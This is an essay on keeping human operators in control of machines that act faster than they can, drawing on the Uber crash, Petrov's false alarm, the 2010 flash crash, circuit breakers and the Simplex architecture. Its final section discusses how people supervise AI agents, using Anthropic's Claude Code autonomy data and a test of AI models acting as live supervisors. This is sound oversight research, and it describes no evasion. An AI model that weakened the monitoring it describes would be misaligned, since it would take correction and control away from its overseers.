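| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, about 74 metres from the point of impact |
| 1.5 | The software places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it |
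| 1.2 | The software places a bicycle fully in the car's path and recognises an emergency |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

The sensors worked, but the software processed their readings incorrectly. It needed Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path, but it discarded them and treated her as a new object whenever it changed her classification. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. For most of the approach, it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

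When the software finally recognised the emergency, it waited one second before responding. Uber had included this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take control. But the car gave no signal when the pause began, so an operator who was looking down could not know that she needed to take over.

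Besides the pause, Uber's limits on braking also restricted how much the car could slow down. Uber capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. The car would therefore have needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking, and it had 1.2 seconds left. Even if the software had started to brake at once, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 56 kilometres an hour instead of 63. Uber later raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20. With that setting and no pause, the impact speed would have been about 37 kilometres an hour.

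The software was also designed not to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the force of a collision. When the pause ended, it sounded the alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown.

The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or about 2 seconds before impact. This figure is cautious, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time to impact. A car that brakes evenly travels only half as far in that time as it would without braking. From 44 miles an hour (71 kilometres an hour), it would stop in about 21 metres, which it would cover in just over a second at constant speed. The last moment to start braking was therefore closer to one second before impact, or slightly earlier to allow the brakes to take hold.

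Vasquez looked up at about that moment, too late to understand what she saw. In the experiments that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to respond to a takeover request. Such a driver would have needed an alert about 3.8 seconds before impact to have time to stop the car. At that point the software still predicted that Herzberg would not enter the car's path, so there were no grounds for an alert. An alert at 1.2 seconds, when the software detected the emergency, would have been too late for almost any driver.

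A faster response would have helped only if the machine had done the braking. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo believed the two systems' radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one set of commands over another. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own system active. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes engaged 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

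Uber ran its own simulation with revised software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided her. Volvo and Uber both had an interest in their results. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and Uber's engineers had revised the software with this crash in mind. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided some independent support for Volvo's result by repeating the scene on a closed course with a standard car of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

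Vasquez was also distracted by a television show she was streaming on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn, when it gave both jobs to one person. After the crash, it went back to two people and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

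### The Soviet false alarm

In September 1983, the danger was that someone would act promptly on a false report. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at the command centre of the Soviet satellite warning system when it reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, so relations were tense. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes that it was Petrov's job to alert his superiors. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false. The Daily Kos blog post *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) says that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch.

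The evidence for this case is much weaker than for the others, because the Soviet Union published no comparable inquiry. Petrov's reasoning is known only from his own later accounts. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* introduces his main reason as something he "later said", and Sweeney's account draws on a Washington Post report from 1999, sixteen years after the event. The retellings agree that the warning was of five missiles and that it was false, but their agreement adds little if, as is possible, several of them go back to the same interviews.

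Petrov said he relied mainly on the number of missiles. He expected a real American attack to be massive, and five missiles could do little damage. Invented figures can illustrate how much the small number might have lowered the chance that the alarm was real. Suppose the chance of a real attack that night was 1 in 100,000, the satellites would certainly detect one, and they raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. The alarm would then have had about a 1% chance of being real. If a false alarm was ten times as likely as a real attack to show only five missiles, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

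The answer depends heavily on the first figure. If the crisis had raised the chance of an attack that night to 1 in 1,000, the alarm would have been as likely to be real as false. Taking the number of missiles into account would then have reduced the chance of an attack only to 9%, which is far too high to ignore. Petrov's argument was sensible but less conclusive than it sounds now.

The four later reports should not have made Petrov much more confident in the first, because they came from the same warning system, and whatever had caused one false report could easily cause five. Petrov also doubted the satellite system in general, according to Physics Today, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the radar would have picked up real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did, so a clear radar screen was not evidence against an attack until that time had passed.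 It is not clear how much of Petrov's decision came before then.

Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, explains that the satellites were supposed to give Soviet leaders a few more minutes to decide how to react. Those minutes were useful if the leaders spent them checking the warning against the radar, but would have made a false alarm more dangerous if the leaders had used them to retaliate sooner.

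The condition for waiting worked out earlier for the chemical vat gives the same result. Draining a healthy vat did far less harm than an explosion, so a small risk of an explosion could justify acting at once. Launching missiles in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war, which is at least as bad as anything the launch could prevent, so it is better to wait. A Soviet general might have objected that an attack could destroy the missiles he needed for retaliation, but that is a reason to protect the missiles so that he can safely wait.

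Sensing failed in this case, and a person's diagnosis made up for it. A faster response would have been worse, and a second, different kind of sensor was going to provide better information within minutes. The design also helped, because the warning went to a person who could doubt it. A system that passed every alarm straight to the leadership would have lacked that check.

It is harder to say what Petrov prevented, because he could not launch anything himself. The National Park Service notes that people credit his decision with preventing a retaliatory strike. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors would still have had to believe the report and decide to retaliate, in even less time than he had. Some of them might have had the same doubts.

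### Judging operators afterwards

An investigator knows how the event ended and can search the records for the signals that pointed to it, while the operator had to pick those signals out of everything else that was happening. A reading that looks like an obvious warning afterwards may have looked ordinary at the time, so judging the operator fairly means considering how often they had seen the same reading when nothing was wrong.

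A shift supervisor told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that the plant's control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Most of these alarms required no immediate response. A tag marking equipment as out of service also covered an indicator light for a valve in the emergency water supply.

The SEC's order does not give the number of similar messages Knight's staff received on other mornings, so it is unclear whether the 97 e-mails should have alarmed them. A message every minute was a strong signal if they usually received none, but the number would not have stood out if they usually received about a hundred. The mention of Power Peg was unusual in either case, but only to someone who remembered that Knight no longer used it.

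The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the NTSB noted that even an attentive driver might have missed her then, because the car was still finishing a curve and drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, which is a fairer starting point for judging Vasquez's response.

The evidence could understate or overstate how early a driver could have seen Herzberg. In the video from the car, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much better than the camera. A police officer who drove the car towards a colleague standing in for Herzberg could see the colleague from 194 metres before the point of impact, but the officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and knew to look for a pedestrian.

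People also judge equally risky conduct differently when they know its outcome. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds, more than four times as long as her last glance before the collision. Nothing happened, and Uber took no notice. After the crash, prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

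Her conduct was wrong whatever the outcome, since Uber's rules prohibited phones and watching the road was her main task. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by overseeing its operators poorly and failing to guard against complacency. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so managers had evidence before anyone died that some operators were not watching the road.

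Hindsight can also make a decision look better than it was. Petrov's reasoning looks wise because the missiles did not exist. If the United States had opened an attack with five missiles, to destroy the Soviet command before a larger launch, the same reasoning from the same evidence would look like a disastrous mistake.

Warnings written before an accident are better evidence, because their writers did not know what would happen. The President's Commission found several. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to respond wrongly to a leak of this kind. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another electricity producer, had analysed the misleading combination of rising level and falling pressure. Neither warning reached the companies that ran the plants.

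Knight had its own warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send faulty orders.

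## Arrangements for machines faster than their operators

Knight's router lost about $10 million a minute while the staff looked for the cause, so training them to search a little faster would not have saved the firm. When operators need that much more time than they have, designers have to change the machine. They can make it work more slowly or wait for permission, make its actions easier to undo, or let another automatic device respond first and leave the person to decide what happens next.

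### Fast loops inside slow ones

Ashby's theory of adaptation explains how a quick automatic response and a slow human one can work together. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked how a nervous system that works mechanically could improve its behaviour. His answer was the ultrastable system, which has two feedback loops. A fast loop corrects ordinary disturbances without changing its own settings. A much slower loop acts only when a vital quantity, such as an animal's body temperature, leaves its limits. It then keeps changing the fast loop's settings until the quantity returns.

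Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces Ashby's example of an autopilot that keeps an aircraft level by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that make it roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, the autopilot responds to a small roll by increasing it, and continues to do so to the end. Ashby's own machine, the Homeostat, would also increase the roll, but only until it passed a limit. The machine's settings would then start to change, and the first suitable setting would bring the aircraft level.

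In lecture slides on Ashby's theory, Di Paolo (2006) says that such a system can handle frequent small disturbances and occasional sudden changes in how it works. The fast loop deals with gusts of wind, and the slow loop deals with the crossed connection.

The arrangement has one condition. The inner loop must keep the process safe for at least as long as the outer loop needs. Suppose the reversed ailerons double the roll every 2 seconds, the slow loop starts to act at 8 degrees, and nobody can recover the aircraft beyond 64 degrees. Three doublings take 6 seconds. If each new setting takes 2 seconds to try and has an even chance of being right, the slow loop gets three tries, and all three fail one time in eight. A pilot who needed 8 seconds to work out what was wrong would always be too late. In general, a deviation that grows at the rate *a* takes

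ln(*M*/*L*)/*a*

to get from the limit *L* to the point of no return *M*. Lowering the limit to 4 degrees would gain another 2 seconds, but ordinary turbulence might then make the slow loop disturb settings that were working.

Ashby's book describes a human task in which time doesn't matter. A student at a microscope has to push the slide to the right to bring in an object that appears on the right. The student is clumsy at first and needs a few days to learn the reversed movement, but the delay does no harm because the slide stays where it is.

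When the outer loop is a person, the inner loop only has to keep the process safe until the person has finished thinking. Such a loop is often much easier to build than one that does the whole job.

### Slowing the machine and making it wait

A designer can find a speed that operators can handle by dividing the tolerable harm by the time operators need to intervene. For example, if a company can absorb £50,000 of wrong payments, and its staff need 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop the program that pays its invoices, the program should pay out at most £2,500 a minute. The 20 minutes should be the time for a slow response, because a limit based on the typical response would be too high in about half of cases.

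The limit also slows genuine payments on ordinary days. The program would take more than 13 hours to pay £2 million of genuine invoices. The company might apply the limit only to new suppliers, from whom mistaken payments are harder to recover. The limit fails if money can leave by another route, or if the staff take a month to notice the fault instead of 20 minutes.

A hold point is a place in a task where the machine must stop and wait for a decision. Builders use hold points too. An inspector checks a foundation's steel reinforcing bars before workers pour the concrete, because afterwards nobody can see or move them.

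Reviewing every step would give up most of the machine's speed. If a task has 200 steps and each review takes 10 minutes, the reviews take over 33 hours. If only four steps are irrevocable, stopping the machine for review at those four takes 40 minutes. The designer has to know which four they are, and the reviewer has to see what each one will do. These hold points fail when the reviewer approves out of habit, as people tend to with automation that has usually been right, or when the harmful step looks harmless. They also fail when the process continues during the review, as when a chemical vat keeps heating up while the controller holds its next instruction.

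### Making actions reversible or small

Making a machine's actions reversible gives its operators more time to intervene. If a company can recall a program's payments for 24 hours, staff who take an hour to find a mistake can still correct it. They need a record of what the program did and a way to restore the earlier state. Much of the burden falls on the supplier, who can't rely on the money for a day. If the supplier ships the goods during that time, recalling the payment no longer fully restores the earlier state.

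Where people can't undo an action, they can start with a small part of it. A firm that has to update 10,000 devices might update 10, then 100, then 1,000, and then the rest, waiting a day between batches, which adds three days. If faults show up within a day, an update that breaks every device it reaches will break only 10.

A small trial cannot reveal a harm that depends on the total. If Wiener's manufacturer had tested his factory at 1% of its planned output, he might have sold every bottle and learned nothing about the glut. Small actions can also add up faster than anyone intended, as they did in the American stock market on 6 May 2010.

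### The crash of 6 May 2010

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. Prices were already falling when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The program sold the contracts in small batches, aiming for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

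This rule is sensible if heavy trading means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon fast automated traders were buying contracts and reselling them to one another. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Their trading raised the volume, and the program responded by selling more. It finished in about 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, when it also took price and time into account.

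At 2:45:28 an automatic device stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. It acts when the waiting stop-loss orders would, if carried out, push the price outside a set range. A stop-loss order tells the exchange to sell if the price falls to a given level, so one such sale can set off the next. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, the price had just fallen 12.75 points, about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell had widened from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points. CME Group said that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and ultimately led to the rally that followed.

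When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose by more than 40 points, although the selling program kept running until about 2:51. The pause probably helped, but CME has an interest in saying so, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. Five seconds gave buyers, many of them using programs, enough time to place orders at prices they already considered cheap, but not enough for anyone to find out why prices were falling.

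The pause covered only futures, and shares of individual companies kept falling. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved abnormally. These stops protected each firm but together removed many of the buyers. Some sell orders were then matched with stub quotes, placeholder offers at prices such as one cent that nobody expects to trade at. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier.

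The exchanges cancelled these trades, which made part of the harm reversible. But a buyer who doesn't know which trades will stand has a reason to stay away during a crash, when the market most needs buyers. CME Group called for uniform rules on cancelling trades, set in advance, and for an end to stub quotes.

The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in a share when its price moved too far, to give more buyers time to arrive. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this made matters worse. No other exchange had the same slow mode, so sellers could send their orders elsewhere. The final joint report did not treat this as a dominant cause, but slowing one machine has this weakness wherever others can do the same work.

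In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. The joint report does not mention him, so its account of the causes may be incomplete.

### Evidence on circuit breakers

In 1988, after the crash of the previous October, American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading after a large fall. They did not halt trading on 6 May 2010 because only a fall of 20% could trigger them after 2:30 p.m., and the market fell by less than half that. In 2012 the exchanges adopted lower thresholds. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close now stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

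The 7% market-wide circuit breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times and the closing prices.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

The working group, made up of exchanges and other industry bodies with advisers from large trading firms, concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without doing harm. Its main evidence was that prices varied less from second to second after trading resumed. But three of the halts came in the first six minutes of the day, when trading is often most erratic, and prices might have settled by mid-morning anyway.

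The usual argument against circuit breakers is that traders rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived it from a model of investors' behaviour. Investors cannot sell their shares during a halt, whatever news arrives, so some prefer to sell beforehand. The price has to fall to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer.

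Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen and colleagues checked this against E-Mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Volatility rose as the market approached a threshold, and rose faster the closer the market came. This fits the model, but a market near the threshold has also just fallen a long way, and large falls tend to bring volatility with or without a circuit breaker.

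The evidence from March 2020 is inconclusive on whether an approaching halt sets off a rush to sell. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls seemed to speed up towards the threshold, but it also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's view that the market stabilised near the threshold on three of the four days. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

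The clearest failure was in China, which in January 2016 introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after the market fell 5% and closed it for the day after a fall of 7%. The breaker tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the response of prices to news. When trading resumed after the first halt, shareholders knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day.

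Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that a threshold should allow for how much a market normally moves, and that regulators should look for direct signs that trading has broken down. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly calculates that a halt triggered by volatility does less damage than one triggered by price. CME's device in 2010 already worked somewhat like this. It responded to an imminent cascade of orders, so traders could not foresee the pause and could hardly rush to sell before it.

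A designer has to worry about the magnet effect when the people or programs that a stop affects can see it approaching and gain by acting first. Most machines do not have this effect; for example, steam pressure does not rise faster because a safety valve is about to open.

### When no answer comes

An automatic stop gives a person time to decide, but the person may be asleep or the link to them may be broken, so the machine needs a default. On many trains, the driver must keep holding down a handle or pedal, and the brakes come on if they release it. This works because a stopped train is usually safe, though not if it is on fire in a tunnel.

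An aircraft in flight can't stop. Pilots work out a decision speed before take-off. If an engine fails below that speed, they can brake to a stop on the runway. Above it, too little runway is left, so they take off on the remaining engines and deal with the failure in the air. The right response to the same fault changes within a second, so a default that always stopped the aircraft would cause serious accidents.

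The designer therefore needs to know which state is safe at each stage of the task, and for how long. For example, a drone might lose its radio link with 40 minutes of fuel left, when the flight home takes 12 minutes and it should land with 8 minutes of fuel in reserve. It can circle for 20 minutes in case the link returns, and then it should fly home. If it circled for more than 28 minutes, it would not have enough fuel to get there.

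Where waiting is safe, the machine should treat the operator's silence as a refusal, because otherwise it would go ahead whenever the radio failed. Where waiting is dangerous, the default should be the safe action that leaves the most choices open. A car whose driver doesn't respond might slow down and pull onto the hard shoulder. If its sensors have failed or there is no shoulder, stopping in a traffic lane may be the best it can do.

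A default also has to still work during the fault that makes it necessary. If a spring opens the vat's cooling valve when the power fails, the cooling doesn't depend on electricity.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

An aircraft that cannot stop needs a backup controller if its main one fails. In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a way to provide this, called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, explains that it combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* lists its three parts: a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that performs less well but is highly reliable, and a safety check that switches between them.

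Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a short routine checks that the items are in order. If they aren't, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts it again. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons and the slow program may take 499,500. The final list is correct no matter who or what sorted it first, as long as the first sorter could not lose or alter any items.

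In a moving process, the switch has to act while the backup can still bring the process back under control. In the chemical vat, any excess heat doubles every 10 minutes, which is a growth rate *a* of 0.069 per minute. Suppose heating and cooling can each change the temperature by at most *U* = 2 degrees a minute. At an excess of *U*/*a*, or about 29 degrees, the reaction heats the vat as fast as full cooling can cool it, so above that the backup cannot bring the temperature back down.

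Between checks, the complex controller might do the worst thing possible and heat the vat at full power. If the checks are *τ* minutes apart, the backup must therefore take over at an excess of

(*U*/*a*)(2e^(−*aτ*) − 1).

This is 25 degrees if the check runs every minute and 12 degrees if it runs every five minutes. At ten minutes it is zero, so the complex controller could not safely stay in charge at any temperature above normal. An operator who looks at the vat every ten minutes therefore cannot replace the switch, however good the backup is.

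This protection requires a second controller and reduces performance somewhat, since the switch will sometimes interrupt a complex controller that was about to correct the excess itself. The calculation also depends on an accurate description of the process. If scale in the pipe has cut the cooling to 1.5 degrees a minute, the backup can recover only from an excess below 22 degrees, and a switch set at 25 will act too late.

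### Supervising the supervisor

The safety check is also a machine that acts faster than its operator. One objection is therefore that if such machines need supervision, the check does too, and adding another supervisor above it would leave that supervisor unsupervised.

Sha replies that the supervisor can be much simpler than what it supervises. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's presentation of Sha's paper, summarises the conclusion that reliability depends less on having several different versions of a program than on having a simple, reliable core for the critical functions. A rough model shows why. It assumes that a program's failure rate rises in proportion to its complexity and falls in proportion to the effort spent on it, and that a complex controller given the full budget completes a mission without failing 90% of the time.

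If the company splits the budget between three versions that vote, each version has three times the failure rate and survives 73% of missions. At least two of the three survive in only 82% of missions, even if they fail independently, so the extra versions make the system less reliable. If the company spends half the budget on a core with a tenth of the complexity, the core survives 98% of missions. The complex controller now fails more often, in 19% of missions, but the core takes over if the switch works.

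People also have months to test a supervisory device before it has to act, even though they can't watch it at that moment, and this answers the worry about endless layers of supervision. Rarely used equipment needs such tests because it can fail without anyone noticing. If a stop device fails unnoticed about once in ten years and is never tested, there is a 63% chance that it will not work after ten years. With a yearly test and prompt repair, it is out of order about 5% of the time on average, and with a quarterly test about 1.25%.

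The data systems that distribute the American circuit breakers' halt messages run a test of this sort four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two. The MWCB Working Group recommended a second, independent calculation of the S&P 500, since every halt depends on that one index. In March 2020, CME still did not receive the halt messages automatically, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in total during these delays.

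The reply is persuasive when the danger has a simple, measurable sign, such as a temperature or a price. A short program can check whether a vat is too hot, but not whether customers will want next month's bottles. A supervisor able to judge that might be as complicated as the factory's own planning system, and as hard to test.

### Limits set in advance

Following Wiener's advice to get the purpose right before starting requires people to foresee where the purpose will lead. Setting limits takes less foresight, because people can rule out some results without predicting everything a machine will do. The company that sold the E-Minis could have kept its goal of selling 75,000 contracts and added a rule to pause if the price fell by 2% in five minutes. It could have set that rule without predicting how the automated traders would behave.

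Such a pause would have left the company holding contracts it wanted to sell if the price had been falling for a good reason. The person who sets the limit also has to know how far the price moves on ordinary days, or the program will keep stopping.

A limit must also be able to stop the machine, which Knight's $2 million account limit could not do. A limit that can stop the machine may still apply to the wrong quantity. Ten accounts that each stay just under $2 million can together hold almost $20 million, so a firm that can't afford to lose that much needs a limit on the total.

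Limits tend to loosen over time because people have a reason to raise them after each needless stop but no reason to lower them after a quiet year. Operators should be able to tighten a limit immediately, while loosening one should require a second person's agreement and a day's wait. The rules should differ because a limit loosened by mistake may go unnoticed until the machine has done harm, whereas one tightened by mistake usually just reduces output.

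## Supervising AI agents

A limit on price or temperature works because somebody knew beforehand which quantity to measure. This is harder to know for an AI agent, which chooses its own steps. If a company asks an agent to tidy its customer records, the agent may read files, write and run a program, delete records and email customers, in an order nobody specified. The company can limit which files the agent opens and how much it spends, but a person has to judge much of the rest, while the agent works or afterwards.

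### Consent, watching and review

Suppose the agent starts deleting 600 records that look like duplicates, but 20 of them belong to separate customers, such as a father and son with the same name and address.

An employee who must approve each deletion sees it before it happens. If the screen shows both records with their dates of birth, he can tell the father from the son. At 10 seconds each, the 600 deletions take him 100 minutes, and after approving a few hundred correct ones he may approve the rest out of habit. An employee who watches and can interrupt the agent sees the deletions as they happen. At five a second, the agent finishes in two minutes, and he would have to spot twenty wrong deletions in a list that moves faster than he can read. A reviewer sees the whole list the next day, perhaps because the son has complained, but by then the records are gone.

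| | What the operator sees | When | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The next action, and perhaps the agent's reason for it | Before it happens | The agent waits |
| Watching | Actions going past, often in summary | While they happen | The agent carries on |
| Review | The full record and the result | Afterwards | The result stands |

The company can have the agent work on a copy of the records, so that its employee sees what the reviewer sees while he can still act on it. He reads the full list of deletions, sorts it by address and finds the doubtful ones before he lets the agent change the originals. Programmers often work this way, with agents that edit a copy of the code. The method doesn't help with actions that can't be tried on a copy, such as sending an e-mail.

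The employee also needs finer control than a stop button gives. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) treats the ability to review as a precondition of control, and describes interventions that temporarily change what a machine does and then let it resume. For example, the driver of a self-parking car can pause it while small children walk past, steer by hand briefly to keep off the ground around a tree, or tell the car to turn back earlier than usual in that one space. Similarly, the employee could hold back all deletions at shared addresses and let the others go ahead. An intervention that disrupts so little is worth making on weak evidence, as cutting the feed to the chemical vat was.

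Herrmann adds that people should not have to monitor an AI system in detail or correct it routinely. If they must, he thinks it makes more sense to replace or reconfigure the system.

### How people supervise a programming agent

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence of how people supervise AI agents. The study is by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic measured turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

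The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the user has little to watch and mostly reads the result. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 270 actions in a 45-minute turn.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

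Anthropic takes the two trends together as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, rather than given up oversight. That fairly describes the change in method, but the trends don't show whether these users supervise better. People who approve every action can correct the agent as they do so and have less need to interrupt it later, so interruptions would probably rise after the switch to monitoring even if people paid no more attention. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

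Users often interrupted agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied corrections or missing technical context. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share was the same at every level of experience, beginners interrupted to correct or inform the agent in about 1.6% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 2.9%.

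Counting the mistakes that got through would settle the question. Suppose beginners face 6 turns in 100 that need an interruption and interrupt 5 of them, while experienced users, with harder tasks, face 18 and interrupt 9. The experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often, but they miss nine bad turns while the beginners miss one. Anthropic's data are as consistent with this explanation as with the reassuring one. An experimenter could test which is right by planting faults in the agent's work and counting how many of them users stop before any damage occurs, much as Mackworth counted missed double steps of his pointer.

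Anthropic looked at nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) made by its customers' agents. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because the classifier used to detect human involvement sometimes found it where there was none. Only 0.8% of all calls appeared irreversible.

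This last figure is encouraging for the use of hold points, because an agent would have to stop for only about eight of every 1,000 calls. But Claude classified the calls one at a time, and a series of actions can do harm that isn't apparent from any single one. For example, a thousand small purchases may each be refundable and still overdraw an account before anyone claims the refunds.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and does so more often than people interrupt it. It stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A good question directs the operator's attention to the right place at the right time. However, an agent that treats the father and son as one customer without registering any doubt will not ask about them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

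Anthropic, which sells the agent it studied, concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The customer records suggest the same, since nobody gives 600 approvals equal care. Users would still need to be "in a position to intervene when it matters", as Anthropic puts it, but its figures do not show how many users are in that position.

### A test of live oversight

A hold point before each irreversible action is useful only if the supervisor can recognise a wrong action and knows what to do instead. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this with AI models as the supervisors. The results are therefore not direct evidence about people, but they show which parts of the job are difficult even for a supervisor that reads everything.

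The agents, which Canale and Soulis call workers, did office tasks for a simulated online retailer. In one kind of task, a worker had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, which meant finding the current policy among outdated ones, subtracting earlier refunds and not confusing the customer with someone of the same name. The supervisor saw the run so far and the proposed action before every refund, cancellation, e-mail or stock adjustment, and before the worker declared the task finished. The supervisor could allow the action or replace it with another. It could intervene only once in each run, and nobody told it whether the run would fail.

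To measure the effect of an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before it. They then let the same worker finish the task five times after the supervisor's action and five times after the worker's original action. Because the worker sometimes recovers by itself, the supervisor's contribution is the difference between the two success rates.

| Supervisor | Intervened in 62 runs heading for failure | Intervened in 25 runs heading for success | Rise in success on the failing runs |
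|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 2 | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 3 | 43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 1 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 8 | 32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 3 | 30.6 points |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, but raised the success rate by less than half. They were much better at noticing problems than at choosing actions that would fix them.

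GPT-6.1 Sol also did better at reviewing failed runs than at supervising them live. When Canale and Soulis showed it the same 62 runs afterwards, told it that they had failed and let it replace any step, it raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 live. In 40% of the runs, it had intervened live at an earlier step than the one it chose in review. Most of its live interventions made the worker read another document or record, after which the worker could still repeat its mistake. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear difference between them. Still, a company might choose a poor live supervisor if it judged models by how well they explained past failures.

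The experiment doesn't account for the time supervision takes, because the simulated office pauses while the supervisor considers its answer. The two best supervisors wrote about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens at each check, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and an average run had 17 checks. The record of a failed run averaged about 14,000 tokens, or perhaps 10,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes to read that record for one small office task.

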